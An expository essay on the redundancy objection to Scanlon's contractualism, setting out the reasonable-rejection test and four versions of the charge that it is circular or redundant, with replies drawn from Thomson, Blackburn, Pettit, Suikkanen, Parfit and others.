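# The redundancy objection to Scanlon's contractualism

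## Scanlon's contractualism and how reasonable rejection works

The redundancy objection is a family of criticisms of contractualism, the theory of right and wrong that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon outlined in 1982 and developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that no one could reasonably reject. Critics argue that anyone applying this test must already rely on moral judgments, or already know that the act is wrong, which would make the test circular or redundant.

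The force of the criticism depends on details of the test that are easy to get wrong, partly because the name "contractualism" is misleading. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, a draft paper he presented at New York University in October 2025, Scanlon half regrets the name because it suggests that morality rests on an agreement, actual or hypothetical. He thinks morality rests on facts about the reasons individuals have to accept or reject principles.

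### Two questions for a moral theory

Scanlon wants his theory to answer two questions. The question of content is what it is for an act to be right or wrong. A complete and consistent list of rights and duties would not answer this question, since it might only organize what a society has trained its members to believe. The question of acceptance is why people should treat moral standards as normally overriding. Scanlon prefers this wording to "Why be moral?" because moral standards also limit what people can demand of others. When morality does not require anyone to help a person in need, that person must have reason to accept going without help.

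The question of acceptance is hard to answer well. In *Contractualism*, a short book on the theory and its rivals, Suikkanen explains the difficulty as a dilemma that goes back to the philosopher H. A. Prichard. Saying that people should do what is right because it is right takes the authority of morality for granted. Saying that others will shun them otherwise gives them a selfish reason, which is the wrong kind. In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon (2025) compares selfish answers to a bribe.

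Scanlon's own answer is that people have good reason to want to live together by standards they can justify to everyone. In the 1998 book he called the relation between people who live this way "mutual recognition". His theory deals only with what people owe to each other, not with everything people call morality. It leaves out faults such as neglecting one's own talents.

### The formula

*Scanlon's Contractualism* (Adams 2001), a critical notice of the book, quotes Scanlon's formula for wrongness from page 153. On this formula, an act is wrong if, in the circumstances, it would be forbidden by "any set of principles for the general regulation of behavior that no one could ...".

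The word "any" is there because more than one set of principles might pass. Scanlon allows that for some activities several principles would do well enough. Adams makes sense of this by suggesting that to reject a set is to refuse to treat it as an acceptable basis for justifying conduct. On this reading, a community can live by one acceptable set without rejecting the others, and an act is wrong when all the acceptable sets rule it out.

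The closing phrase describes a hypothetical agreement. "Informed" excludes agreement based on false beliefs about the consequences of acts. "Unforced" excludes agreement obtained through threats or because the other person has a weak bargaining position. "General" means that the principles are for everyone to share. Suikkanen explains that actual consent would be a poor substitute because some people are so modest that they accept less than their share or put up with mistreatment. If actual consent were the test, mistreating them would be right. Under the formula, mistreating them is wrong because they *could* reasonably reject the principles that license it, whether or not they ever do. A stubborn refusal also doesn't make an act wrong. According to Scanlon's 1982 essay, *Contractualism and Utilitarianism*, an adequate justification remains adequate even if the person who hears it will not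 accept it.

### Why principles and not single acts

A principle in Scanlon's sense is a general claim that certain considerations are, or are not, sufficient reason to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. It is looser than a rule such as "never lie". Under the principle of keeping promises, for instance, having given someone an assurance is normally a conclusive reason to do as one said. The principle allows exceptions, such as when a third party is in serious need, but nobody can state in advance exactly how serious the need must be. In the 2025 draft, Scanlon describes such principles as schemas, which people need judgment to apply.

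Scanlon asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, rather than whether anyone has good reason to object to a particular act, because people have reason to care about things that no single act contains. One of these is assurance. A person wants not only that nobody enters her house or reads her letters, but also to be able to count on this. She can do so only if she has grounds to believe that others accept a principle against intruding. Scanlon connects this with what John Stuart Mill called "security".

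Burdens also add up within one life. Scanlon takes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined polluting acts that each cost another person less than ten cents or shorten a life by less than a minute. Each act looks trivial alone, but half a million acts that each took half a minute from the same person's life would take nearly six months. This sum does not combine different people's losses, since one person bears them all. Burdens on the people who act add up in a similar way. A principle that required a small sacrifice for a stranger every time the occasion arose could reshape a life, even though making the sacrifice once may hardly matter.

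Scanlon has since refined his account of the pollution case. He now thinks most acts of this kind are wrong because they break an established norm that people need, and that the accumulated harm explains why they need it. Where no such norm exists yet, he thinks people owe some effort to establish one, as well as behaving well themselves.

### Which reasons count

To find out who could reject a principle, a contractualist imagines that people generally accept it and considers the lives they would lead. Suikkanen, following Scanlon's 1998 book, uses "standpoint" for the life someone would come to live under a principle, and "burdens" for the features that make that life less worth choosing and so give the person grounds to object to the principle.

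These objections must rest on personal reasons, which people have because of how living under the principle would affect their own lives. Nobody can object on behalf of a crowd by adding its members' losses together. Another person's suffering also does not count as one's own burden, although Suikkanen notes that the distress of witnessing it can ground an objection, usually a weaker one.

The reasons are also generic, in that anyone in that position would have them, whatever their particular tastes and aims. A man who hates being thanked, for instance, has no special objection to a principle of gratitude. Suikkanen's introductory chapter *Contractualism* gives examples of generic reasons, including physical harm, poverty, ill health, and being unable to trust others or to make free choices. Loss of well-being is a ground for objecting, but Scanlon denies that it is the only one or that it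 is a common measure of the others. Control over one's own body, for example, counts in its own right.

Impersonal reasons do not depend on how any individual fares. Examples include the goodness of an outcome as a whole and the value of an ancient tree or monument apart from anyone's enjoyment of it. Scanlon grants that there can be very serious reasons not to destroy such things, and that people may naturally call their destruction wrong in a broad sense. He excludes these reasons as grounds for rejecting principles because they do not concern what one person owes another. Someone who would lose the chance to visit the monument, however, has a personal reason and may object on that basis.

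### What makes a rejection reasonable

Almost any principle burdens somebody, so if having an objection were enough for rejection, people could reject almost any principle. Scanlon therefore makes rejection comparative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* describes the basic case, in which a principle burdens one person but every alternative places a greater burden on someone else. The first person has an objection but cannot reasonably reject the principle, because someone would have a stronger objection to any alternative.

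"Reasonable" has a fairly thin meaning here. According to the 2025 draft, what it is reasonable for people to do is what they have sufficient reason to do, given a specified range of considerations. Likewise, what it is reasonable to believe is what the available information gives one sufficient reason to believe, and calling a belief unreasonable in this sense is not a moral criticism. In the contractualist test, the considerations are the objector's personal reasons and the opposing personal reasons of others. Scanlon also stipulates that the objector is looking for principles that other people with the same aim could not reasonably reject. He accepts that these specifications have moral content, but argued in 2025 that this does not defeat the theory's purpose.

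A case from the 1998 book, which Suikkanen retells, shows how much this differs from adding up welfare. During a World Cup final, equipment in a transmitter room falls on a man called Jones and gives him extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him means cutting the broadcast to millions of viewers for fifteen minutes. A classical utilitarian adds up the lost enjoyment and, with enough viewers, leaves Jones where he is. Scanlon compares Jones's objection with that of any one viewer, who would lose fifteen minutes of football, and concludes that Jones can reasonably reject a principle that lets the broadcast continue.

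The worst-off person's complaint does not automatically prevail, however. In the 1982 essay, Scanlon considers a principle that produces the highest average welfare but leaves some people, "the Losers", extremely badly off. He compares it with a more equal alternative. The strength of the Losers' complaint depends on how bad their position is in absolute terms, how much better the alternative would be for them, and what others would have to give up. Critics dispute whether anyone can make such comparisons without a moral judgment.

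In 1998 Scanlon weighed each objection against only the strongest objection on the other side. He now considers that too strict. If a rescuer can save either one stranger on one rock or five on another, he thinks a principle that permits saving the one fails to take everyone's reasons into account. He still holds that a principle can be reasonably rejected only if some individual has a sufficient personal reason to reject it.

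Scanlon's theory differs from two better-known kinds of social contract theory. John Rawls had people choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance". Because they do not know who they will turn out to be, self-interest leads them to consider everyone. Scanlon's people know who they are, and they consider others because they want to be able to justify themselves to them. In bargaining theories such as David Gauthier's, each party pursues its own advantage and values justification to others only as a means to it.

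### The Rescue Principle, step by step

The Rescue Principle from the 1998 book illustrates the whole procedure. Under it, it is wrong not to prevent something very bad, or relieve another person's dire plight, when one can do so at a slight or even moderate sacrifice. In the 2025 draft, Scanlon works through the philosopher Peter Singer's famous pond case, in which a passer-by can save someone from drowning.

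Suppose the alternative is a principle that permits passers-by to walk on whenever they prefer to. We then compare the positions of the person in the water and the passer-by, though anyone might occupy either over a lifetime.

Under the permissive principle, the person in the water may die, and everyone else lives without the assurance that a stranger will help when helping is easy. Under the Rescue Principle, the passer-by gets wet and loses some time, and everyone has to be ready to do the same. These reasons for objecting to the principles are all generic, since nobody needs unusual tastes to want to survive or to prefer an uninterrupted walk.

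Rescue in this case is only a minor burden. Scanlon adds that a duty to rescue others does not make a claim to rescue less valuable, since being pulled out of the water is worth just as much to someone who might have to pull out somebody else another day. He concludes that the reason for wanting this claim is clearly sufficient for rejecting the permissive principle. The passer-by's objection to the Rescue Principle is real but much weaker than the drowning person's objection to the permissive principle. The permissive principle therefore fails and the Rescue Principle stands, so it is wrong for the passer-by to walk on.

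Repeated rescues complicate the verdict, as they should if burdens add up within a life. Someone who often walks past a pond where unsupervised children play might face one rescue after another. Scanlon allowed for this in 1998 by counting the efforts a person has already made, so that the principle does not demand unlimited sacrifice. In the draft he adds that her burden gives her reason to reject any principle that permits people to do nothing to lighten it, for example by putting up a fence or hiring a lifeguard.

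The same comparison is supposed to answer the question of acceptance. If the passer-by complains about the lost time and the ruined shoes, others can reply that the principle takes his reasons "just as seriously as anyone else's". Scanlon thinks the standards are worth accepting, for both the passer-by and the person in the water, because people can give each other this reply.

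## Four versions of the objection

Judith Jarvis Thomson raised the objection in *The Realm of Rights* (1990), between Scanlon's first essay on contractualism (1982) and his book (1998). Her example is torturing babies for fun. Suikkanen (2005) reports her argument in *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections*. Anyone would reject a principle permitting such torture because the torture is plainly cruel and wrong. But if its wrongness explains why people would reject the principle, the fact that they would reject it cannot explain why the torture is wrong.

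Thomson and Scanlon agree that the torture is wrong and that people have strong reason to reject a principle permitting it. They disagree about which of these facts explains the other.

### What the critics claimed

Scanlon responded to Thomson at several points in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), but reviewers soon raised similar objections. Blackburn's 1999 review begins with an old complaint about Rawls, that people behind the veil of ignorance are not really making a contract, since they no longer differ in any way that matters and are all making the same rational choice. Blackburn thinks Scanlon has a similar problem, because once people set their differences aside and look for principles using reasons they all share, the formula reduces to something like "try not to act so that people have a complaint against you".

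Blackburn then asks what the complaints would be. Suppose people could reasonably reject a principle because it leads to "vast inequalities of wealth". He asks why the inequality isn't already what is wrong with the principle, and why anyone should make a "detour" through a hypothetical agreement.

Blackburn also draws on a concession by Scanlon, who says that the grandeur, beauty and complexity of natural objects give people compelling reason not to harm them, and that imagining a trustee who rejects principles on their behalf would add nothing. In that case, Blackburn suggests, misery, pain and death may also provide compelling moral reasons "just by themselves". This puts pressure on Scanlon to explain why a person's pain should provide reasons in a different way from the beauty of the Grand Canyon. It doesn't settle the matter, because Scanlon's concession is about things outside what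 people owe to each other. Blackburn leaves it to future doctoral students to judge whether the book's answers succeed.

Philip Pettit reviewed the book in the *Times Literary Supplement* the same year. According to Suikkanen, Pettit argued that people would naturally object to principles on grounds such as injustice or harm to the general good. These are already moral reasons, and people have them whether or not anyone imagines a negotiation. In *Dos interpretaciones del contractualismo de Scanlon*, the Spanish translation of a longer paper from 2000, Pettit calls such grounds "lower-order" and contrasts them with the higher-order fact that the act is unjustifiable.

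Suikkanen cites Colin McGinn's 1999 review in *The New Republic* for a similar point. If people reject principles on moral grounds, the theory adds little to our understanding of morality, because those grounds are part of what it is supposed to explain.

Frances Kamm's example, from a 2002 article, is brutal killing. Paletta (2014), in *The Structural Competence of Contractualism*, groups it with Thomson's and Blackburn's examples because in each of them a single consideration, such as brutality or inequality, seems to settle that something is wrong. Suikkanen cites Kamm's article for a different argument, that people already have enough reason not to do such things and don't need another from contractualism. This argument is about why people should not kill brutally, whereas Paletta's reading is about why such killing is wrong.

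In 2005, Suikkanen listed seventeen philosophers who had made objections of this kind since Scanlon's book appeared. The objection evidently occurs readily to Scanlon's readers, but the number of philosophers who have made it does not measure its strength. The seventeen also did not all make the same complaint.

Michael Ridge defends Scanlon against these critics, though he is often mistaken for one of them. In *Saving Scanlon* (2001), he describes their view that reasonable rejection is an "unhelpful epicycle", a needless complication in the explanation, in order to refute it. Despite its title, his 2003 paper *Contractualism and the New and Improved Redundancy Objection* also defends Scanlon, by arguing that an act's wrongness gives people a reason they need.

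### Circular grounds

Commentators have sorted these criticisms in different ways. Suikkanen groups them into problems with the procedure and problems with motivation. Nicholas Southwood, whom Paletta follows, distinguishes the charges that contractualism is redundant, that it is circular, and that it depends on something more fundamental. Dividing them into four is more useful here because it separates arguments that need different replies.

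The charge of circular grounds concerns the reasons people have for rejecting a principle:

1. Contractualists explain an act's wrongness by saying that people could reasonably reject any principle permitting it.
2. In central cases, people's reasons for rejecting the principle are moral ones, such as that the act is wrong, cruel or unfair.
3. An explanation of wrongness that relies on moral reasons is circular.
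4. The contractualist explanation is therefore circular in these cases.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extreme version, in which people reject a principle because it permits wrong acts. Only someone who already knows which acts are wrong can then use the test, and that person doesn't need it. A milder version replaces "wrong" with "unfair", so that judgments of unfairness alone determine which acts are wrong.

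Adams argues that circularity would not be a serious worry if Scanlon were offering only a criterion for telling which acts are wrong, because people can legitimately rely on some of their moral beliefs while testing others. But Scanlon also wants to say what wrongness is, and someone puzzled about that learns little from an answer that already uses the idea.

Most defenders of Scanlon deny premise 2, holding that people reject principles because of how those principles would affect their own lives. Scanlon himself has more recently questioned premise 3, arguing that some moral content is harmless.

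### Circular weighing

Even if nobody's objection is a moral one, someone still has to decide which objection is stronger. The charge of circular weighing is that this decision depends on moral beliefs:

1. Whether people can reasonably reject a principle depends on how strong their objections are compared with other people's objections to the alternatives.
2. Scanlon supplies no common measure of strength, so people have to use their judgment.
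3. In making this judgment, they rely on what they already believe about right and wrong.
4. An explanation of wrongness that relies on those beliefs is circular.
5. The contractualist explanation is therefore circular.

The Rescue Principle shows why critics such as Brad Hooker and Colin MacLeod find premise 3 plausible. Anyone who applies the principle has to decide what counts as a moderate sacrifice. Someone who already believes in demanding duties to strangers may think losing a week's wages is moderate, while someone who doesn't may think it is far too much to ask. Both can present their answers as judgments about how strong the objections are, although the answers may only repeat what they already believed about the duty to help.

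Adams finds the same difficulty in Scanlon's treatment of free riding, in which people exempt themselves from a rule because enough others are following it to produce the benefit. Scanlon says that people can reasonably reject principles permitting harmless free riding because such principles are unfair. But he would surely agree that some unfairness is too minor to be worth prohibiting. One must therefore judge that free riding is unfair enough for people to require each other not to do it, and Adams thinks this is very close to judging that free riding is wrong.

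Those who reply to this charge deny premise 3, arguing that people can compare burdens by asking what anyone has reason to want or avoid, without first deciding what is right.

### Explanatory redundancy

Blackburn's remark about a "detour" suggests a charge that has nothing to do with circularity. It concerns wrong-making features, the features of an act that make it wrong:

1. Contractualists say that an act is wrong because people could reasonably reject any principle permitting it.
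2. People could reject the principle because of some feature of the act, such as the pain it causes.
3. This feature is enough to explain why the act is wrong.
4. If the feature is enough, the fact that people could reject the principle adds nothing to the explanation.
5. Rejectability therefore adds nothing to the explanation of why the act is wrong.

The critic objects that the contractualist has found the right explanation and then added an unnecessary step. To make this objection, the critic need not claim that pain is a moral notion, or that anyone needs a moral judgment to compare it with other burdens.

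The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a related but weaker complaint about torture, that the victim's suffering is much more salient than the fact that the victim could reject a principle. The feature of an event that people notice first need not explain it. They may notice smoke, for example, before anyone finds the faulty wiring. To establish redundancy, critics have to show that the suffering completely explains the wrongness.

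Some defenders deny premise 1, because they take rejectability to be what wrongness is, not what makes acts wrong. Others deny premise 3, because an act can have the same feature and still be permissible.

### Motivational redundancy

The remaining charge concerns Scanlon's answer to the question of acceptance, which relies on people's reasons for wanting to justify themselves to others. Critics reply that people usually already have a better reason to avoid wrongdoing:

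1. Contractualists say that an act's wrongness gives people a reason not to do it, namely that they could not justify it to others.
2. The facts that give people reason to reject a principle permitting the act are also reasons not to do the act.
3. These facts are sufficient reason not to do it.
4. A further reason is redundant when people already have sufficient reason.
5. The reason that contractualists add is therefore redundant.

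Suikkanen illustrates premise 2 with simple cases. The reason not to punch people is that it hurts them, and the reason not to shoot them is that it kills them. These reasons already seem sufficient before we think about principles.

Critics also use one of Scanlon's own arguments against him. Scanlon describes how he felt when he read Peter Singer's 1972 essay about famine in Bangladesh and saw how wrong it was not to help. He thinks utilitarians cannot account for this feeling by saying that he had failed to follow an abstract principle about maximizing welfare. Critics ask whether it explains the feeling any better to say that he had failed to follow a principle no one could reasonably reject. The thought that people were starving and he was doing nothing seems enough to explain it.

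Philosophers reply to the objection by denying either premise 3 or premise 1. Some give cases in which people would lack sufficient reason without the fact that the act is wrong, which would make premise 3 false. Others reject premise 1 because they think contractualists don't mean to add a reason.

### Why one reply is not enough

Thomson's case shows that a contractualist can answer one of these charges and still face the others. Suppose he tries to avoid circular grounds by describing the torture without moral words, so that a trustee for the baby objects to the permissive principle because of the terrible pain it would allow people to cause. The objection no longer relies on a moral notion, but explanatory redundancy is harder to avoid, because the pain looks like a complete explanation of why the torture is wrong.

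Weighing the objections may be circular as well. The torturer can object to a principle forbidding torture because he would lose some fun. Everyone agrees that the baby's objection is stronger, but they could reach this verdict in two ways. They could compare how bad the agony is with how good the fun is, as they might compare two experiences in a single life. Or they could refuse to give any weight to pleasure in cruelty, which looks like a moral judgment. If the torturer would enjoy himself enormously, a contractualist may be tempted to rely on that moral judgment to secure the verdict. The argument would then be circular even though the baby's trustee mentioned only pain.

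A contractualist can answer the charge of explanatory redundancy by saying that to be wrong is to be unjustifiable, and that the pain makes this act unjustifiable. Rejectability is then what wrongness consists in, while the pain explains why this act is wrong. But this is a claim about what wrongness is, and Adams thinks circularity does harm in claims of that kind. If the trustee objected that torture is cruel, and "cruel" already implies "wrong", the contractualist's account is still circular even though it is no longer redundant.

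What explains why an act is wrong also need not be what motivates people to avoid it. A statute explains why murder is illegal, but few people need the statute as a reason not to commit it. In the same way, rejectability might explain why torture is wrong even if the baby's pain gives the torturer all the reason he needs to stop. Conversely, torture might be wrong simply because it hurts the baby, even if the torturer needs the further reason that it is wrong because the pain is not his own.

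### The Euthyphro question

Thomson's disagreement with Scanlon resembles the question in Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Even if the gods love all pious acts and no others, that doesn't settle which fact explains the other. Similarly, even if people could reasonably reject any principle that permits a wrong act, we can still ask whether the act is wrong because they could reject such principles, or whether they could reject them because the act is wrong.

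Some words clearly apply to things because people approve of them. Pettit's example is "U", a word that fashionable Londoners once used for whatever their circle accepted. Cloth napkins were U and paper ones were not, only because of that circle's approval. Thomson's example suggests that wrongness does not depend on approval in this way.

The comparison with Plato also shows how Scanlon's appeal to reasons answers one objection but invites another. If the gods love certain acts for no reason, piety seems arbitrary. If they have a reason, that reason seems to be what makes the acts pious, and their love seems to add nothing. Scanlon avoids arbitrariness because people can reasonably reject a principle only if they have sufficient reason to. But critics can then ask why those reasons don't explain an act's wrongness directly.

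Blackburn suggests an answer that Socrates' two alternatives leave out. The pain may explain both why the torture is wrong and why people would reject a principle permitting it, so that neither of these facts explains the other. On Thomson's view, contractualists have the explanation backwards, and anyone who accepts it in both directions is explaining in a circle, whereas on Blackburn's view contractualists have added an unnecessary step.

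### The dilemma

Critics often combine the charges into a dilemma. Paletta illustrates it with Cheater, a man who sleeps with the fiancé of his best friend, Betrayed. A contractualist considers the principle that people should be loyal to their friends. Cheater can object that it limits his freedom. Betrayed can object to any principle that makes loyalty optional, because close friendships depend on trust. Betrayed's objection is stronger, so the contractualist accepts the loyalty principle and concludes that Cheater acted wrongly.

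The critic then asks whether disloyalty and the pain it causes are moral considerations. If they are, the contractualist has relied on moral considerations that the theory did not supply. If they are not, it is unclear why they bear on whether Cheater acted wrongly.

The second possibility must be stated carefully, because facts that are not moral in themselves often bear on what is wrong. The fact that a glass contains poison bears on whether a host may hand it to a guest, but it does so because it is wrong to poison people. The contractualist's difficulty is to explain, without assuming a principle of that kind in advance, why Betrayed's pain counts against what Cheater did.

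Paletta describes a similar dilemma about weighing objections. If the standard for comparing them has no moral significance, letting it decide what is wrong is arbitrary. If it has moral significance, it seems to be the real basis of morality, and the rest of the theory merely applies it. Paletta quotes Tamra Frei's version, which concerns agent-neutral standards, those that do not refer back to the person whose reasons are in question. Frei writes that if the decision rests on such a standard, the problem "has been merely pushed back a level". A contractualist who shows that Betrayed's pain is not a moral consideration therefore still has to explain what makes Betrayed's objection stronger than Cheater's.

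## Whether the reasons for rejecting a principle are already moral

The charge of circular grounds depends on the premise that people reject principles for moral reasons, and whether they do depends partly on what makes a reason moral. If a woman has a toothache, the claim that she has reason to want it to stop is normative, because it goes beyond describing what she feels, but it isn't moral, because it implies nothing about what anyone owes her. Scanlon relies on this distinction in the 2025 draft. He accepts that deciding how strong a reason is always requires a normative judgment in addition to the plain facts, such as hours of pain or years of life. But he thinks this does not make contractualism circular, insofar as judgments about reasons are not judgments of right and wrong.

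A ground for rejecting a principle is therefore circular only if it depends on a view about what people owe each other. To test a ground, we can imagine someone who has not yet formed any such view and ask whether she would still have reason to object on that ground. She would clearly have reason to object to pain, but not to object that the principle permits wrong acts. The grounds that critics cite most often, such as inequality, cruelty and unfairness, are harder to classify.

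### The general good and inequality

Pettit's and Blackburn's examples included harm to the general good and vast inequalities of wealth. Scanlon can easily answer this part of their charge because he doesn't let anyone reject a principle for impersonal reasons. Suikkanen explains that an objection has to refer to the person who makes it, as in "my pain", "my projects" or "harm to my friends". "This principle would reduce the general good" doesn't refer to the person objecting, so no one can use it to reject the principle.

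Suppose a principle allows people to inherit without limit, and after some generations a few families own nearly everything. Blackburn's critic wants to reject the principle because of the inequality. Under Scanlon's restriction, a woman born into a poor family has to say what the inequality does to her. She might say that she can't afford an education, that her employer can dictate terms because she has nowhere else to go, and that her neighbours look down on her. She would have reason to dislike all of this even if she had no opinion about whether the inequality was unjust. But if the rich and poor families lived on separate islands and could not affect each other, nobody could reject the principle because of the inequality alone. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself may think this result is mistaken, but it is not circular.

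*Contractualism, Root and Branch*, Darwall's review essay on Scanlon's collected papers, traces how Scanlon came to handle inequality in this way. In "Rights, Goals, and Fairness" (1978), Scanlon treated fairness and equality as valuable states of affairs, so a right had something in its favour if it promoted them. By 1982 he started from the grounds individuals have for accepting or rejecting principles rather than from the value of outcomes.

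### Why exclude impersonal reasons

A critic may suspect that Scanlon excludes impersonal reasons only because they would cause him trouble. Suikkanen agrees that avoiding the redundancy objection would not justify the exclusion, and suggests two other justifications. The first is that people deliberate from within their own lives, and contractualism brings other people's points of view into that deliberation, much as we do when we ask someone to imagine how an act would feel to the victim. The second is that the exclusion explains why small benefits to many people don't justify a great burden on one. The second justification is weak because it starts from a moral verdict, and Scanlon no longer tries to secure that verdict by refusing to consider numbers.

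In 1998 Scanlon excluded impersonal reasons by definition, on the ground that they do not concern what one person owes another. Darwall shows why someone might want more than a definition by imagining a utilitarian in the tradition of Henry Sidgwick, who thinks it self-evidently rational to aim at the greatest happiness of all. She could say that it is unreasonable for people to object to a heavy burden if their bearing it increases total happiness. In 1982 Scanlon would have replied that he doubted whether any moral properties have a force independent of what people could agree on. Darwall points out that the utilitarian could share this doubt and still hold her view.

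Darwall argues that her claim is really ruled out by an idea present even in Scanlon's early essays, that people have equal standing to demand justifications from one another. An article on the website Politika similarly describes the subject of contractualism as the part of morality in which people make legitimate demands of each other on their own behalf. If this is the subject, the exclusion has a rationale independent of avoiding circularity. That rationale seems moral, since it assumes that everyone has equal standing. But it settles who may object and on whose behalf, and nobody has to cite it as an objection. The complaint of the woman born into a poor family, for example, is about her education.

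The exclusion still creates a problem, which is clearest in Scanlon's treatment of animals. In the 2025 draft, he says that contractualist morality applies only to rational beings, because only they can have reason to accept or reject moral standards. He also says that what happens to other animals can give people reasons that it is morally objectionable to ignore. A dog's pain therefore counts directly, while a person's pain counts through the principles that the person could reject. Blackburn asked why pain should work so differently from the beauty of the Grand Canyon, and we can ask the same about a person's pain and a dog's. Scanlon answers that people can live with each other on terms they can justify to each other, which they cannot do with dogs. This explains why hurting a person involves more than ignoring a reason. It doesn't show that a person's pain lacks the direct force of a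 dog's, and in the 1998 book Scanlon said that people have reason to prevent both.

### Parfit's case about future people

In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, a 2016 talk, Parfit calls the exclusion of impersonal reasons the "Impersonalist Restriction" and argues that Scanlon should drop it. He accepts that Scanlon may define a contractualist sense of "wrong" in which impersonal reasons are irrelevant. But he thinks Scanlon should make the bolder claim that acts wrong in this sense are also wrong in other senses, such as being blameworthy. Scanlon's definition cannot settle which reasons bear on whether an act is blameworthy.

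Parfit's example is a community that has to choose between two energy policies. What he calls the selfish policy is somewhat better for people alive now, but it will greatly lower the quality of life more than a century later. It seems obvious that the people living then could object. But they run into what Parfit elsewhere called the non-identity problem:

1. A large policy affects whom people meet and when they have children, so after a century the two policies would have led to different people being alive.
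2. The people who live with the effects of the selfish policy have lives worth living, and they would never have existed under the other policy. The selfish policy is not worse for them, so they have no burden to cite.
3. The people who would have had better lives under the other policy never exist, so they cannot object to anything.
4. If only personal reasons count, it seems that none of these people could reject a principle permitting the selfish policy.

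Parfit concludes that people should be able to reject the principle because the policy makes things go much worse, even though it is worse for no one.

A contractualist could reply that the selfish policy is wrong only in the broad sense in which destroying an ancient monument is wrong. This reply is awkward for Scanlon, who wrote in 1998 that restricting what we owe to each other to people now alive "seems obviously too narrow". A better reply relies on generic reasons. Whoever is alive a century from now will have reason to want clean air and fertile land, and a contractualist might say this is enough for an objection. But the objector would not exist without the policy she was objecting to. It is unclear how a policy can burden a position without being worse for anyone who actually occupies it.

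Dropping the restriction would not make contractualism circular, at least on Parfit's account of what makes outcomes good or bad. He thinks one outcome is worse than another when everyone has stronger impartial reasons to want the other. Someone could recognize these reasons without any view about what people owe each other. Pettit may be right to call harm to the general good a moral reason, but it need not be the kind of moral reason that would make the explanation circular.

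If people could reject principles on impersonal grounds, Scanlon's theory might lose what sets it apart from consequentialism. Parfit thinks this change would make little difference to most contractualist reasoning, because people can usually appeal directly to effects on their own well-being. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Parfit needs impersonal grounds to argue that the best version of contractualism supports the same principles as rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow the rules that make things go best. Many people are drawn to contractualism as an alternative to such views. And if people could reject a principle simply because it made things go worse, a critic could fairly ask why the worse outcome doesn't condemn the principle by itself.

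### Cruelty

Excluding impersonal reasons does not rule out objections to cruelty, because victims object that someone is treating *them* cruelly, not that there is cruelty in the world. "Cruel" is what the philosopher Bernard Williams called a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates an act. If the evaluation is moral, a person who objects to cruelty has already judged the act to be at least partly wrong.

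Suikkanen replies that only the descriptive part of "cruel" serves as the objection. To discuss whether a principle permits cruel acts, people must know what such acts are like well enough to recognize them. Cruel acts cause severe physical or psychological damage, and the victim objects to this damage. People then compare the objection with the reasons others might have for wanting to be free to cause such damage, and those reasons are hardly ever good enough. On this account, "cruel" gets its moral force from the result of the comparison. To call an act wrong because it is cruel is to say that nobody can justify causing that kind of damage.

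For example, a doctor on a remote expedition might set a climber's broken leg without an anaesthetic, and a kidnapper might cause his captive just as much pain by twisting her leg. The climber and the captive both have reason to object to principles that let people hurt them so badly. But the climber has a stronger reason to object to a principle that forbids the doctor to help, because he would then never walk properly again. The captive has no such reason to object to a principle that forbids what the kidnapper does, and the kidnapper can cite only the ransom he hopes to get. We can therefore conclude, without first deciding whether either of them is cruel, that it is reasonable to reject a principle permitting what the kidnapper does but not one permitting what the doctor does.

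Williams doubted that anyone can take a thick concept apart like this. As Suikkanen reports his view, people apply such a concept in response to how the world is, but they cannot learn when it applies without also learning and accepting its normative force. Replacing it with a description and a bare "ought" would probably damage the ethical knowledge they have through using it. Suikkanen's own description of cruelty suggests that Williams is right. A boxer can cause severe damage without being cruel, and someone who taunts a lonely man can be cruel without causing severe damage. It is hard to list injuries that would cover all cruel acts and nothing else.

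But a contractualist doesn't need such a list to say what a particular victim's objection is. The captive can say that it hurt terribly when the kidnapper twisted her leg, and the lonely man can say that the taunts made him ashamed to leave the house. Neither has to use the word "cruel", and both would have reason to avoid that pain or shame even if they had never thought about what people owe each other. The victims' reasons could therefore be non-moral even if Williams is right about the concept of cruelty.

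His view causes more difficulty for a contractualist who wants a general principle against cruelty, because it may be impossible to say which acts the principle covers without using the word "cruel". The contractualist could settle for several narrower principles against torture, taunting and so on, or rely on people's judgment to see what such acts have in common. Suikkanen is therefore more convincing about what individual victims object to than about where the concept of cruelty as a whole gets its force.

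Some victims object to more than the damage done to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends contractualism by saying that torture is morally much worse than similar injuries from a lightning strike because it is an affront to the victim's dignity. This affront is separate from any injury a doctor could find. If contractualists rely on it, they have to explain how someone can object to it without already having a moral view.

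### The same burden by race and by lot

The same problem arises when people object to how a principle assigns a burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a principle that distributes benefits and burdens by race with one that distributes the same benefits and burdens at random. For example, a town with two racial groups of equal size might have to house half its residents next to a noisy factory for a year. The first principle would house all the members of one group there, while the second would choose individual residents by lot.

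A woman who has to live by the factory hears the same noise under either principle. If only the noise counted, her objection to the racial principle would be no stronger than a lottery loser's objection to the lottery. Yet it seems clear that she can reject the racial principle. The Encyclopedia explains that this principle treats her race as a relevant reason to burden her, and so fails to respect her status as a person.

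Part of her objection may be that the lottery would have given her an even chance of avoiding the noise, while the racial principle gives her none. Wanting a chance to avoid the noise is no more a moral reason than wanting to avoid it. But suppose the town tosses a coin to decide which racial group will live by the factory, so that everyone has the same even chance as in the lottery. Many people would still object to sorting residents by race, so the noise and the odds cannot be the whole explanation.

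Scanlon discussed such objections in the 1998 book. According to Suikkanen, he held that someone in the woman's position can object both to the concrete effects on her life and to others treating her by different standards. Since he counts more than losses of well-being, she doesn't have to show that the racial principle makes her unhappier than the lottery would.

Scanlon still mentions unfairness in the 2025 draft when he explains why it is wrong to break an established practice that everyone needs. He adds the condition that the practice is not itself "unnecessarily burdensome or unfair". This suggests that a practice can be unfair even if it imposes no unnecessary burden.

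Critics think morality enters the argument here, since the woman's objection seems to rest on a judgment about unfairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that "unfair", like "wrong", is a conclusion people reach by comparing objections, not something that happens to an individual. It says her actual objection is that the principle "illicitly places weight on an inappropriate moral distinction". But this reply does not help much as it stands, since "illicitly" and "inappropriate" seem just as moral as "unfair".

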